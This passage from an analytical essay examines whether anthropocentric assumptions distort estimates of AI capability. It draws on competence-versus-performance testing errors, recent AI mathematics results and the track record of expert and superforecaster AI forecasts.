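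This result concerns perceived threat, which is closer to a risk judgement than liking a painting is, but still isn't a probability estimate. It suggests alarm, as does *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review that describes anxiety about the boundary between humans and machines and connects it with threats to human uniqueness. The present evidence does not show that belief in human uniqueness makes the public underestimate technological risk, and for feelings about AI it mostly favours the opposite view. The best support for the claim of underestimation is Wang's finding about competence, which applies only to the capability term.

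Researchers could test directly, without much difficulty, whether believers in human uniqueness give lower estimates of what AI will be able to do, higher estimates of the harm that would follow, or both. They would need to add the scale that Giger and colleagues built to a survey of AI risk estimates, and ask about capability and harm separately. Such estimates have already been collected from the public. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70% during a talk and discussion at Harvard, and people who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more. Researchers would also need to ask how much each person knows about AI, because ignorance of recent progress could make someone both more confident that humans are unique and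 less likely to expect much of machines.

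## Judging machine ability by human standards

Forecasts of what machines will be able to do usually start from tests of what they can do now. Many of these tests, and most of the habits of interpreting their results, come from research on people. Human-centred assumptions can therefore affect estimates of machine ability even when nobody feels threatened by machines.

### Competence and performance

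Psychologists distinguish competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it on a test. Some define competence as knowledge, so a critic could object that a machine doesn't know anything. Millière and Rathkopf therefore use definitions that fit any system. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

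A researcher can observe only performance and has to infer competence from it. With people, psychologists know roughly what can go wrong, such as a participant misreading the instructions. They know much less about language models, which may pass or fail a test for reasons that would never affect a person's score. A researcher who compares a person's and a model's scores on the same test is assuming that the same incidental factors affect both.

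In the final version of their paper, published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026, Millière and Rathkopf name two errors, auxiliary oversight and mechanistic chauvinism, that make models look less capable than they are.

### When something incidental blocks the machine

Auxiliary oversight is the assumption that if a model fails a test of some ability, it must lack that ability. It ignores anything else in the task that might have caused the failure.

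Millière and Rathkopf give an example from grammar. In "The key that the guards carry is rusty", the verb "is" has to agree with "key", not with the nearer noun, "guards". Nesting one clause inside another makes this harder, as in "The key that the guard whom the prisoners fear carries is rusty". In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on difficult sentences of this general kind. The models seemed not to have fully learned the rule.

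Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback before the test, while the models got the sentences with no explanation of the task. In 2023 Lampinen gave language models a few worked examples first, to roughly match the people's preparation. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the human participants had faced. A few examples are not enough to teach English grammar, so these models probably had the ability already.

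The form of a question can also obscure a model's ability. Answering questions about grammar, for example, is a separate skill from using it. Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", to be answered with 1 or 2. They also measured directly to which sentence each model assigned the higher probability. The direct measure often gave better results.

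Sometimes a model gets a question wrong because it hasn't had enough computation. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can process a problem for more or fewer steps before it answers. They gave it a sentence about someone who tried to make lamps by putting glow sticks in jars but had to get larger jars, and the model had to fill in what had been too big. After a few steps it favoured "jars", and after more steps, without any retraining, it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

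It is not always clear what counts as incidental. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person at letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places.) Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly unless they can run code. People have to count too, but they can glance back at the shuffled alphabet.

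A determined defender could excuse any failure by calling its cause incidental. Millière and Rathkopf propose counting a cause as incidental if it lies in parts of the system that do not contribute to its successes. Applying this test properly means examining the model's internal workings, which is difficult. An easier check, which Lampinen used, is to remove the supposed obstacle and see whether performance recovers. Without such a retest, the claim that the model could really do the task is only a guess.

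### Denying an ability because it works differently

Mechanistic chauvinism is the assumption that if a model matches or beats the average person by a substantially different method, its solution cannot be general, and so the model lacks real competence.

Millière and Rathkopf illustrate this with a hypothetical model that adds numbers. Suppose one model has memorised the sum of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999, a table of a million entries, and another has learned a general procedure unlike the one children learn at school. Both answer every sum in the table correctly, but only the second can answer 1,000 + 1. The second model is competent at addition despite its unfamiliar procedure. Testing models on sums outside the table shows whether their methods generalise, which matters more than whether those methods resemble ours.

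Real networks can contain memorised answers and a general procedure at the same time. Nanda and colleagues studied small networks that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 is 2. A network could form a general procedure while its memorised answers still interfered with its test results, until further training removed those answers. Someone who tested the network at that stage and concluded that it had only memorised answers would have been wrong.

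In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes how his research group in Cambridge tried to work out how humans prove interesting theorems so that computers could do the same. Language models can now prove such theorems without the group's insights. Anyone who had assumed that a machine must first copy the human method would have expected this much later, if at all.

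Critics might answer that human thought is the obvious standard, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and the models learned from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf accept it as a starting point but object to making it a requirement, and particularly to including physical make-up in the definition of an ability. If "reasoning" is defined as something that brains do, then no computer will ever reason, but that follows from the definition and doesn't help a forecaster predict what computers will do.

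### Unfair tests and idealised humans

Researchers who study animals met these problems earlier. In the 1990s the primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word anthropodenial for a blindness to humanlike characteristics in other animals, or to animal-like ones in ourselves. He thought scientists were so anxious to avoid anthropomorphism that they made the opposite mistake. One of his examples was the gibbon, which was thought less intelligent than other apes because it did badly on tasks that involved picking things up from a flat surface. Gibbons have long, hook-like hands suited to swinging through trees. In the 1960s Benjamin Beck tested them on a string-pulling task with the strings raised to about shoulder height, and they solved it easily.

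De Waal's case for attributing mental states to apes also relied on the evolutionary argument that if two closely related species behave alike, similar mental processes probably lie behind the behaviour. That argument does not apply to a language model, which shares no ancestor with us and has learned from an enormous amount of human text. The lesson about unfair tests still applies to machines.

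The philosopher Cameron Buckner has named a further error, anthropofabulation. In Millière and Rathkopf's summary, it combines a human-centred definition of a mental ability with an exaggerated idea of how well humans exercise it. For example, the LessWrong forum user djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that a few years ago people mocked the leading models for failing to multiply numbers consistently. Most people can't reliably multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads either, so the mockery compared a model answering immediately with a person using pencil and paper.

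### When a human test flatters a machine

Tests designed for people can also make a machine look better than it is. In people, abilities tend to occur together. Someone who passes a medical exam can almost certainly follow a conversation and notice that a patient has fainted, though the exam covers neither. Examiners rely on this without thinking about it. A machine that passes might have the exam knowledge and little else, or it might have been trained on very similar questions.

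In the summer of 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A gold medal is a promising sign of research talent in a person. Terence Tao, for example, won one as a boy and later won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* warned against drawing the same conclusion about a machine, because a research problem can take nine years rather than the nine hours of an Olympiad. Tao observed that what AI can do depends on how it is tested. The Olympiad's president said that the organisation could not validate the methods or the amount of computation involved. The conditions were unequal here too, but this time they could have favoured the machines.

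The warning was right about what the medal proved, but it did not follow that AI was a long way from doing research. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians ran a test called First Proof, which gave AI ten research problems to solve in a week. No model came close to solving them all, and Scientific American took this as a sign that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. Probably few mathematicians could have solved all ten in a week either, so the standard was rather idealised. Eight months later, OpenAI published full or partial solutions to 372 open problems.

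Ibrahim and Cheng argue that human templates affect much more than testing. In their position paper, which the Association for Computational Linguistics published in July 2026, they analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic wording was common and increasing. They identify five assumptions that influence how researchers develop language models, one of which is that a model has to reason in natural language. They grant that such assumptions are often useful but think they may hold the field back, and they present alternatives to each. The model that Geiping and colleagues built does its extra processing without putting anything into words, so anyone who assumed that reasoning requires language and judged the model by its text would miss most of its reasoning.

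Counting words cannot show how much harm the assumptions do. A researcher can write that a model "thinks" and still test it carefully.

### Does AI mainly find counterexamples?

Until recently, one could argue that AI's successes in mathematics were of a limited kind. A mathematician can settle a general claim by proving that it holds in every case or by finding a counterexample, a single case in which it fails. The number 9, for example, refutes the claim that every odd number above 1 is prime. As The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* explains, someone looking for a counterexample can keep guessing until a guess works. That suits a machine, which can guess quickly and without tiring, so people could accept the results and still believe that real proof needed a human.

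In August, Schneier (2026) wrote in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* that AI's advances generally fell into two categories, counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. The evidence for this included an OpenAI model's disproof in May of the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem about 80 years old. Gowers discussed the prominence of counterexamples in an August blog post, but he also wrote that language models could find proofs of difficult statements.

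OpenAI's October release counts against the belief about counterexamples. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that most of the release's 372 results were general proofs and only 78, or 21%, were counterexamples. The most famous result since then is also a proof. In November, according to djbinder, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

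A share of 21% refutes the claim that AI mainly finds counterexamples, at least for this model and the problems OpenAI gave it. Determining whether AI relies on counterexamples more than people do would require the same figure for human results. Of the dozens of open problems that djbinder says were solved within a few months, AI systems solved some alone, and people with heavy AI assistance solved others.

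The belief was not clearly an anthropocentric bias. People who held it in August had a few famous results as evidence and a sensible explanation of why machines would be good at searching. They may have generalised from too small a sample, as Turing thought people did when they judged all machines by the dull ones they had seen. Repeating the claim now would be harder to defend, as would treating counterexamples as second-rate only when a machine finds them.

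The other half of Schneier's description, that AI applies known techniques, could be true without being much of a limitation. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of responses to OpenAI's October release, the mathematician Roman Sauer repeats the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks that they apply again and again. One of Sauer's own tricks, along with two papers that rely on it, appeared in the solutions to two of the problems. Sauer calls these solutions "deeply creative" and the two problems as far apart as they could be. If this is how good human mathematicians work, then anyone who objects that AI "only reuses known techniques" is comparing it with a genius who invents everything from nothing, the kind of exaggeration that Buckner described.

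The number of failures needs to be interpreted with the same care. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model's 372 results covered roughly 9% of them. Quoting the 372 alone would exaggerate its success. But each result took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of use of OpenAI's top public service. The same model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in a far larger effort lasting 88 hours. With more computation, it might therefore have solved some of the other 3,600 problems. Nobody outside the company can say how many, because OpenAI had not released data on which problems the model failed to solve, as the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) pointed out.

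### Solving problems and understanding them

On 11 September 2026, before most of these results appeared, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration about AI companies and mathematics. Tao, one of the signatories, posted the text as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The medallists accept that language models can solve major open problems in many fields. They object that the companies use such problems as a benchmark, when solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

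According to the medallists, solving a famous problem used to be good evidence that understanding had advanced. It nearly always required new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn them from a textbook. If a machine can produce solutions without that process, a solution no longer guarantees that understanding has advanced. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

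This could be a case of changing the standard once machines have met the old one, like the older AI effect. In Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*, a mathematician with 45 years' experience says that over the past century the field came to attach more prestige to solutions and proofs than to understanding, and that AI is now forcing mathematicians to rethink what they value. The Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* asks whether fear has led them to argue for their own interests. Some mathematicians have gone further than the declaration. Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, does not think the AI-generated proof is maths at all, and compares it to reaching the top of Everest by helicopter and calling it mountaineering.

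But the medallists' standard predates 2026. Collas (2026) quotes the American mathematician William Thurston, himself a Fields medallist, who wrote in 1994 that what mathematicians produce is human understanding. At that date he can hardly have been trying to exclude language models. He wasn't speaking for all mathematicians, though. Gowers declined to sign the declaration partly because he thinks mathematicians vary, in that some solve problems in order to understand and others seek understanding in order to solve problems. He had said the same in an essay 25 years earlier. He worries that the declaration could be read as saying that a large part of the profession, including him, has the wrong attitude.

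There is also evidence that the proxy has weakened. OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes problem ran to 166 pages but contained little of the explanation that mathematicians normally give. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis first appeared as 17 million lines of computer code. A computer can check such a proof, but the answer arrived well before any human could understand the argument. As in the warning about the Olympiad, the medallists' reasoning is that an achievement that reliably indicates something else in a person may not indicate it in a machine.

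In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that what counts as understanding also changes. Nguyen's example is the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof spread over thousands of pages and too large for any one person to absorb fully. Nguyen works for a company that builds AI systems, but the example is fair. It shows that mathematicians have accepted results that no individual fully understands, though not that they should be content with many more of them.

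The declaration seems sound as a claim about what mathematics is for, though mathematicians' views seem somewhat more varied than it suggests. Its implication that only people can supply the understanding is doubtful. The medallists write that AI-conceived ideas would never become "fully alive" without willing mathematicians to develop them. This could express a value, that mathematics matters because people understand it, which no machine's abilities could refute, or it could be a forecast that AI will be unable to simplify and connect ideas. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, distinguishes the two. He wants to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, but acknowledges that someone might be happy to leave understanding and applying the ideas to AI as well.

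### How these errors would move P(capability)

Auxiliary oversight can make an estimate of a model's ability much too low. Suppose a forecaster thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack some ability, and the model then fails a test of it. If the forecaster assumes that a model with the ability would fail 5% of the time and one without it 95% of the time, the probability that the model has the ability drops from 50% to 5%. But if the test suits models so badly that even a competent one would fail 40% of the time, the correct probability is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95), or about 30%, which is six times the forecaster's estimate.

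If the model passes instead, the same assumptions raise the probability to 95%. But if half of all models without the ability would pass anyway, because the questions resemble their training data, the correct figure is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50), or about 66%. The numbers are invented, but they show that reading machine scores as human scores can make an estimate much too high or much too low.

Better tests would correct both mistakes but not mechanistic chauvinism, because someone who discounts every success achieved by an unfamiliar method will keep a low estimate of the model's ability however many successes there are. It helps to define a capability by its results, as in "The model can find and prove new theorems." People can check that claim, and the method then matters only as evidence of whether the model will handle new cases.

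The medallists concede in their declaration that AI can prove theorems, so the declaration gives no reason to lower the probability that it can. It might lower the probability that AI can do scientific research unaided, if research needs a kind of understanding that machines lack. The mathematician in Nautilus believes that current models would not have come up with the questions that led to compressed sensing, the mathematics behind faster MRI scans. That may be true, but nobody has tested it, and the record of First Proof suggests that it may not hold for long.

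To estimate risk, a forecaster also has to decide how reliable an ability needs to be. A system that solves 9% of the hard problems it is given can change a field if attempts are cheap and a computer can pick out the correct answers, even though a surgeon with that success rate would be useless.

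## Whether expert forecasts of AI show the bias

If belief in human uniqueness distorts experts' forecasts of AI, they should underestimate machines more on tasks that people prize as human than on tasks that seem mechanical. They should also underestimate AI more than technologies that don't compete with people, such as batteries. A forecaster who is merely cautious about everything new would show neither difference.

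*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI experts, noted that experts on politics had predicted less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation. It suggested that checking forecasts of AI milestones against outcomes would in time show how reliable individual AI experts are.

Early forecasts were poor. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on two benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, including MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was at the far upper end of what they had considered possible.

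Steinhardt repeated the exercise for 2023, and forecasters again guessed too low. Reviewers disagree about who did worse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that the AI experts were further off than the forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, while superforecasters still guessed too low. If the later account is right, the researchers learned from their mistake, which people defending a cherished belief do not do.

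### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock runs with two colleagues, began a much larger test. It recruited 169 people to forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Some were experts, and the rest were superforecasters, most of whom had forecast short-term geopolitical questions accurately in Tetlock's earlier research.

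Accounts of the two groups' sizes conflict. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives totals of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but also says 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI risk. The totals were probably swapped, which would mean there were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Only about 30 people answered the AI risk questions as AI experts.

The tournament ran from June to October. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, one of the organisers, explains that participants first forecast alone. They then revised their forecasts in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, again in mixed teams, and once more after seeing other teams' conclusions. The organisers paid prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful.

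By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The results on AI appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
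| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, superforecasters had given these outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

Suppose each figure is the chance of a result at least as good as the one that occurred. The four outcomes were not independent, because the same advances in language models raised all the scores. The superforecasters' figures therefore put the chance of all four somewhere between about 1 in 32,000 (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023), which assumes independence, and 2.3%, the smallest figure, which assumes the outcomes always occur together. Even the upper limit is low, so the superforecasters were probably wrong about how fast language models would improve, and not just unlucky. For the experts the range is about 1 in 500 to 8.6%,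 so their forecasts were less badly wrong.

It is harder to say whether the errors were largest on the most human tasks. Both groups gave the lowest probability to a gold medal at the Olympiad, which takes ingenuity, but that is also a harder target than the others. They gave the highest probability to the result on understanding a long passage, the closest of the four tests to an everyday human skill. None of the questions involves humour, love or morality, the kind of attribute that Santoro and Monin classed as distinctively human.

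One tournament question did concern a prized human activity. Experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050. Both groups expected this sooner than a single system that could pass a long Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems and learn an old video game. Their median dates for that system were 2046 for experts and 2060 for superforecasters. People who thought creative writing would be the last human ability AI matched would probably not have put the bestsellers first. The comparison is rough, since the second forecast requires one system to do four things, and a book can sell for reasons unrelated to its quality.

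### Climate technology as a comparison

The tournament also covered technologies that do not rival any human ability. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high and the experts' 60 times.

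Someone cautious about all new technology would have underestimated these technologies too, so general caution cannot be the only reason for the low forecasts of AI. A belief in human uniqueness would produce this contrast, but so could other things. A company can raise a benchmark score by training a new model, whereas capturing carbon requires someone to pay for large plants and build them. Forecasters who expect every technology to advance at a moderate pace will be too pessimistic about the fast ones and too optimistic about the slow ones, whatever they think of humanity.

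Superforecasters expected less change than experts did, both in AI and in hydrogen and carbon capture. This made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about the other two technologies. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. A general tendency to expect little change would explain these differences without assuming that superforecasters have a higher opinion of human beings than experts do.

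### From capability to extinction

The tournament also gives some idea of how much a low estimate of capability lowers an estimate of risk. AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Extinction here included a fall in population below 5,000. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, their figures were 12% and 2.13%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that experts across all fields put the chance of extinction from any cause at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%.

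After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour completely and cheaply would exist by 2070. Among the superforecasters who replied, the median estimate of extinction by 2100 was 1% with that assumption, compared with 0.225% for extinction caused by AI without it. Among AI experts, the corresponding figures were 6% and 2%. The comparison is inexact because the later question didn't specify the cause of extinction, but the ratio between the two groups' estimates fell only from about nine to six with the assumption. Most of their disagreement was therefore about the harm that would follow if such AI existed.

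A later study by the Forecasting Research Institute supports this. It brought together 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Yet according to Karger, the sceptics thought there was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains, close to the concerned group's 88%. The sceptics' confidence therefore did not come from a belief that machines could never match the human mind.

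The people who forecast recent events best disagree about extinction. The Institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the tournament's peer-reviewed paper, reports that the strongest proponents of AI risk made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the outcome can't later embarrass them. That habit would lead these participants to exaggerate the danger.

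The extinction figures also depend on who took part. About 42% of the experts, but 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. Karger recalls three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. The wording of the question can matter even more. When the researchers asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower.

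### The expert panel and the Millennium Prize problems

The Institute's other large project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report the first three surveys of the panel's 339 experts, who include leading computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies.

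Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP (2025) asked experts for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey. The median expert gave 60% for 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. A news summary by Bazir also reports 20% for 2030, but this figure is less certain because Murphy and colleagues' own summary mentions only 2040.

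AI met this standard twice within fifteen months. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge guided the approach but said that Claude was far ahead by the end. The proof was written in the computer language Lean, and the community that maintains Lean certified the proof the next day.

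Other forecasters had answered stricter versions of the question. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires that AI solve a problem without human help and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof. The 17 respondents gave a 26.5% chance of this happening before 2030, with a median date of December 2035. The Riemann proof might not qualify under those rules because of Alpöge's guidance. In late 2025, forecasters answering another Metaculus question (isinlor, 2020) gave a 38% chance that the next solution to a Millennium problem would come from AI.

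The early solution is evidence against the panel's forecast but does not prove it wrong, because events with a probability of 20% should happen one time in five. Suppose that, before the results, someone thought the experts' 20% and a higher figure of 60% were equally likely to be correct. An early solution is three times as likely if the correct figure is 60%, so the probability that 60% is correct rises from 50% to 75%. A reasonable person could still think the experts had judged well and been unlucky.

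The result looks worse for the experts because it came so early. A 20% chance spread evenly over the period to the end of 2030 puts only about 4% in the first year, and OpenAI published its solution almost exactly a year after the survey closed. The Riemann proof adds less evidence than it would on its own, because a second success is less surprising once models can solve one problem of this difficulty. Famous surprises are also a biased sample of forecasts, so a fair assessment would score all the experts' questions, including those that resolved as expected and that nobody wrote about.

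The panel also underestimated AI progress in programming. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected AI to solve 33% of the problems on a difficult programming benchmark by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score within weeks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The score represents only five correct answers out of 15, but the median forecast had allowed five years for it. Few people would call programming essential to being human, so if experts underestimate AI as badly there as in mathematics, it is less likely that they are protecting something they think of as human.

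The panel's experts have also revised their views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, as they had nine months earlier. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed. The superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts in 2022, but now expected some milestones sooner than the experts did. For AI that can reliably complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, the superforecasters' median date was 2028 and the experts' was 2030.

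Both groups still thought artificial general intelligence was a long way off. The survey defined it as a commercial system that can outperform nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree it existed before 2100. Assuming it did, their median date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' median date would be later, probably in the late 2050s.

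The panellists did not explain away the new achievements, though they may have raised their forecasts too little. The survey predates the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results, so later surveys will be a better test of how the panellists respond when machines achieve something mathematicians had prized for over a century.

### One-year forecasts for 2025

In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people predicted how AI would develop during 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, later reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most of the median forecasts for benchmarks were close:

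| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters' errors do not fit the pattern that a belief in human uniqueness would produce. They predicted AI's performance on very hard mathematics almost exactly, but underestimated its performance on hacking by 20 percentage points. They also underestimated its performance on routine computer work, such as adding page numbers to a document. Their largest error was about revenue rather than a human ability. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of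 the year, and the figure was $30.4 billion.

These forecasters were unusual, however. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Such a group contains few defenders of human superiority, so its success does not show that other forecasters are free of the bias. Within the group, though, Epoch AI found that those who expected human-level machines soonest predicted no better than the rest. They should have predicted best if doubts about machines had been distorting the forecasts.

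Timing may also partly explain the good results. Predicting one year ahead is easier than predicting three, and by the start of 2025 people who followed AI knew that earlier forecasts had been too low.

### What the forecasters gave as their reasons

Forecasters often explained their numbers in writing, which makes it possible to look for causes other than bias. One is failure to follow a trend. In the tournament, a simple program that continued the current trend did at least as well as individual forecasters, and so did one that assumed no change. Epoch AI concluded from the explanations for Cybench that some people had stressed the benchmark's difficulty without extrapolating from past scores. This could be a sign of bias if people refused to extrapolate only where human abilities were at stake, but forecasters also departed from the trend on climate technology, in the opposite direction.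 Even following the trend wasn't enough to forecast AI revenue, which grew almost fivefold when many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

Forecasters may also have underestimated AI because they relied on past experience. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar) reports that the tournament teams who expected slow progress pointed to about 75 years of over-optimistic predictions about AI. They cited driverless cars, where the last tenth of the problem had turned out to need most of the work, and doubted that larger models alone would be enough. These arguments led them to underestimate AI, but they rest on evidence, and a forecaster with no feelings about human standing could have made all of them. Superforecasters are particularly likely to reason from base rates, the frequency of similar events in the past. Their estimates of the risk of extinction from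 asteroids and other natural causes, where the past is a good guide, were almost identical to those of the experts.

Some forecasters expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, because a high score suggests that a model could help attackers and would attract scrutiny. They were predicting the published score, so even someone who thought highly of the model could have predicted a low one. This mistake was about how companies behave, and it doesn't show what the forecasters thought machines could do.

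A few of the explanations use humans as the standard. One tournament team reported that some members thought AI "requires a greater understanding of human mental processes". Theorem-proving has shown that machines need not copy human methods, so the argument is a human-centred error, and it lowers the forecast. But it was one of dozens of arguments, and nothing indicates how much weight its supporters gave it.

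Superforecasters also became much more sceptical when a question involved replacing people. Their median date for a system that could do the four tasks, including the Turing test, was 2060, but they gave only a 13% chance that AI would be able to replace all human labour by 2070. This might be because they believed humans are unique, or because replacing all human labour is far harder than passing four tests.

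Turing recognised that hardly anyone would openly say they wanted humans to remain superior. The lack of such statements is therefore weak evidence that this wish did not influence forecasts. Forecasters' explanations are more useful for showing that they had other reasons.

### Turing's remark about intellectuals

If Turing was right that intellectual people are especially unwilling to accept thinking machines, and if that unwillingness affects their forecasts, then professors and other experts should expect less of AI than the general public does.

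The panel found the reverse, with experts expecting faster progress than the public. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, compared with 50% for the median member of the public. Experts thought AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by then, and the public thought 10%. In the 2026 survey, the public's median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks was 2037, seven years later than the experts'. Inattention does not seem to explain the gap, because Murphy and colleagues found that members of the public who had forecast well in other studies did not expect systematically more or less progress than those who had forecast badly. The German survey by Brauner and colleagues also suggests that experts expect more from AI than the public does.

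Experts know more about AI, though, and knowledge could raise their forecasts by more than pride lowers them. A fairer test would compare people who are equally knowledgeable about AI but differ in how much they value intellect. Comparing professions is a rough version of this test, and the computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry on the panel gave similar forecasts. If intellectual pride had a strong effect, the academics might stand out, but all four groups do intellectual work for a living. Pure mathematicians probably have the most to lose in Turing's sense, and no survey has compared their forecasts of AI mathematics with those of equally well-informed outsiders. So the evidence goes against Turing's claim as a general account of who underestimates AI, but pride may still have a small effect.

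### A comparison that could isolate the bias

None of these projects measured how strongly forecasters believe in human uniqueness, so none can show that the belief caused an error. The projects also compared tasks that differ in many ways besides how human they seem. Researchers could deal with both problems by adding a few questions to an existing panel.

They would first ask a separate group of people to rate a long list of AI tasks by how distinctively human each one is. Comforting a grieving person or writing a funny sketch would probably rate high, and scheduling deliveries or finding faults in a circuit would rate low. The forecasters would then complete Giger and colleagues' scale, reworded to apply to AI in general, and take a short test on recent AI.

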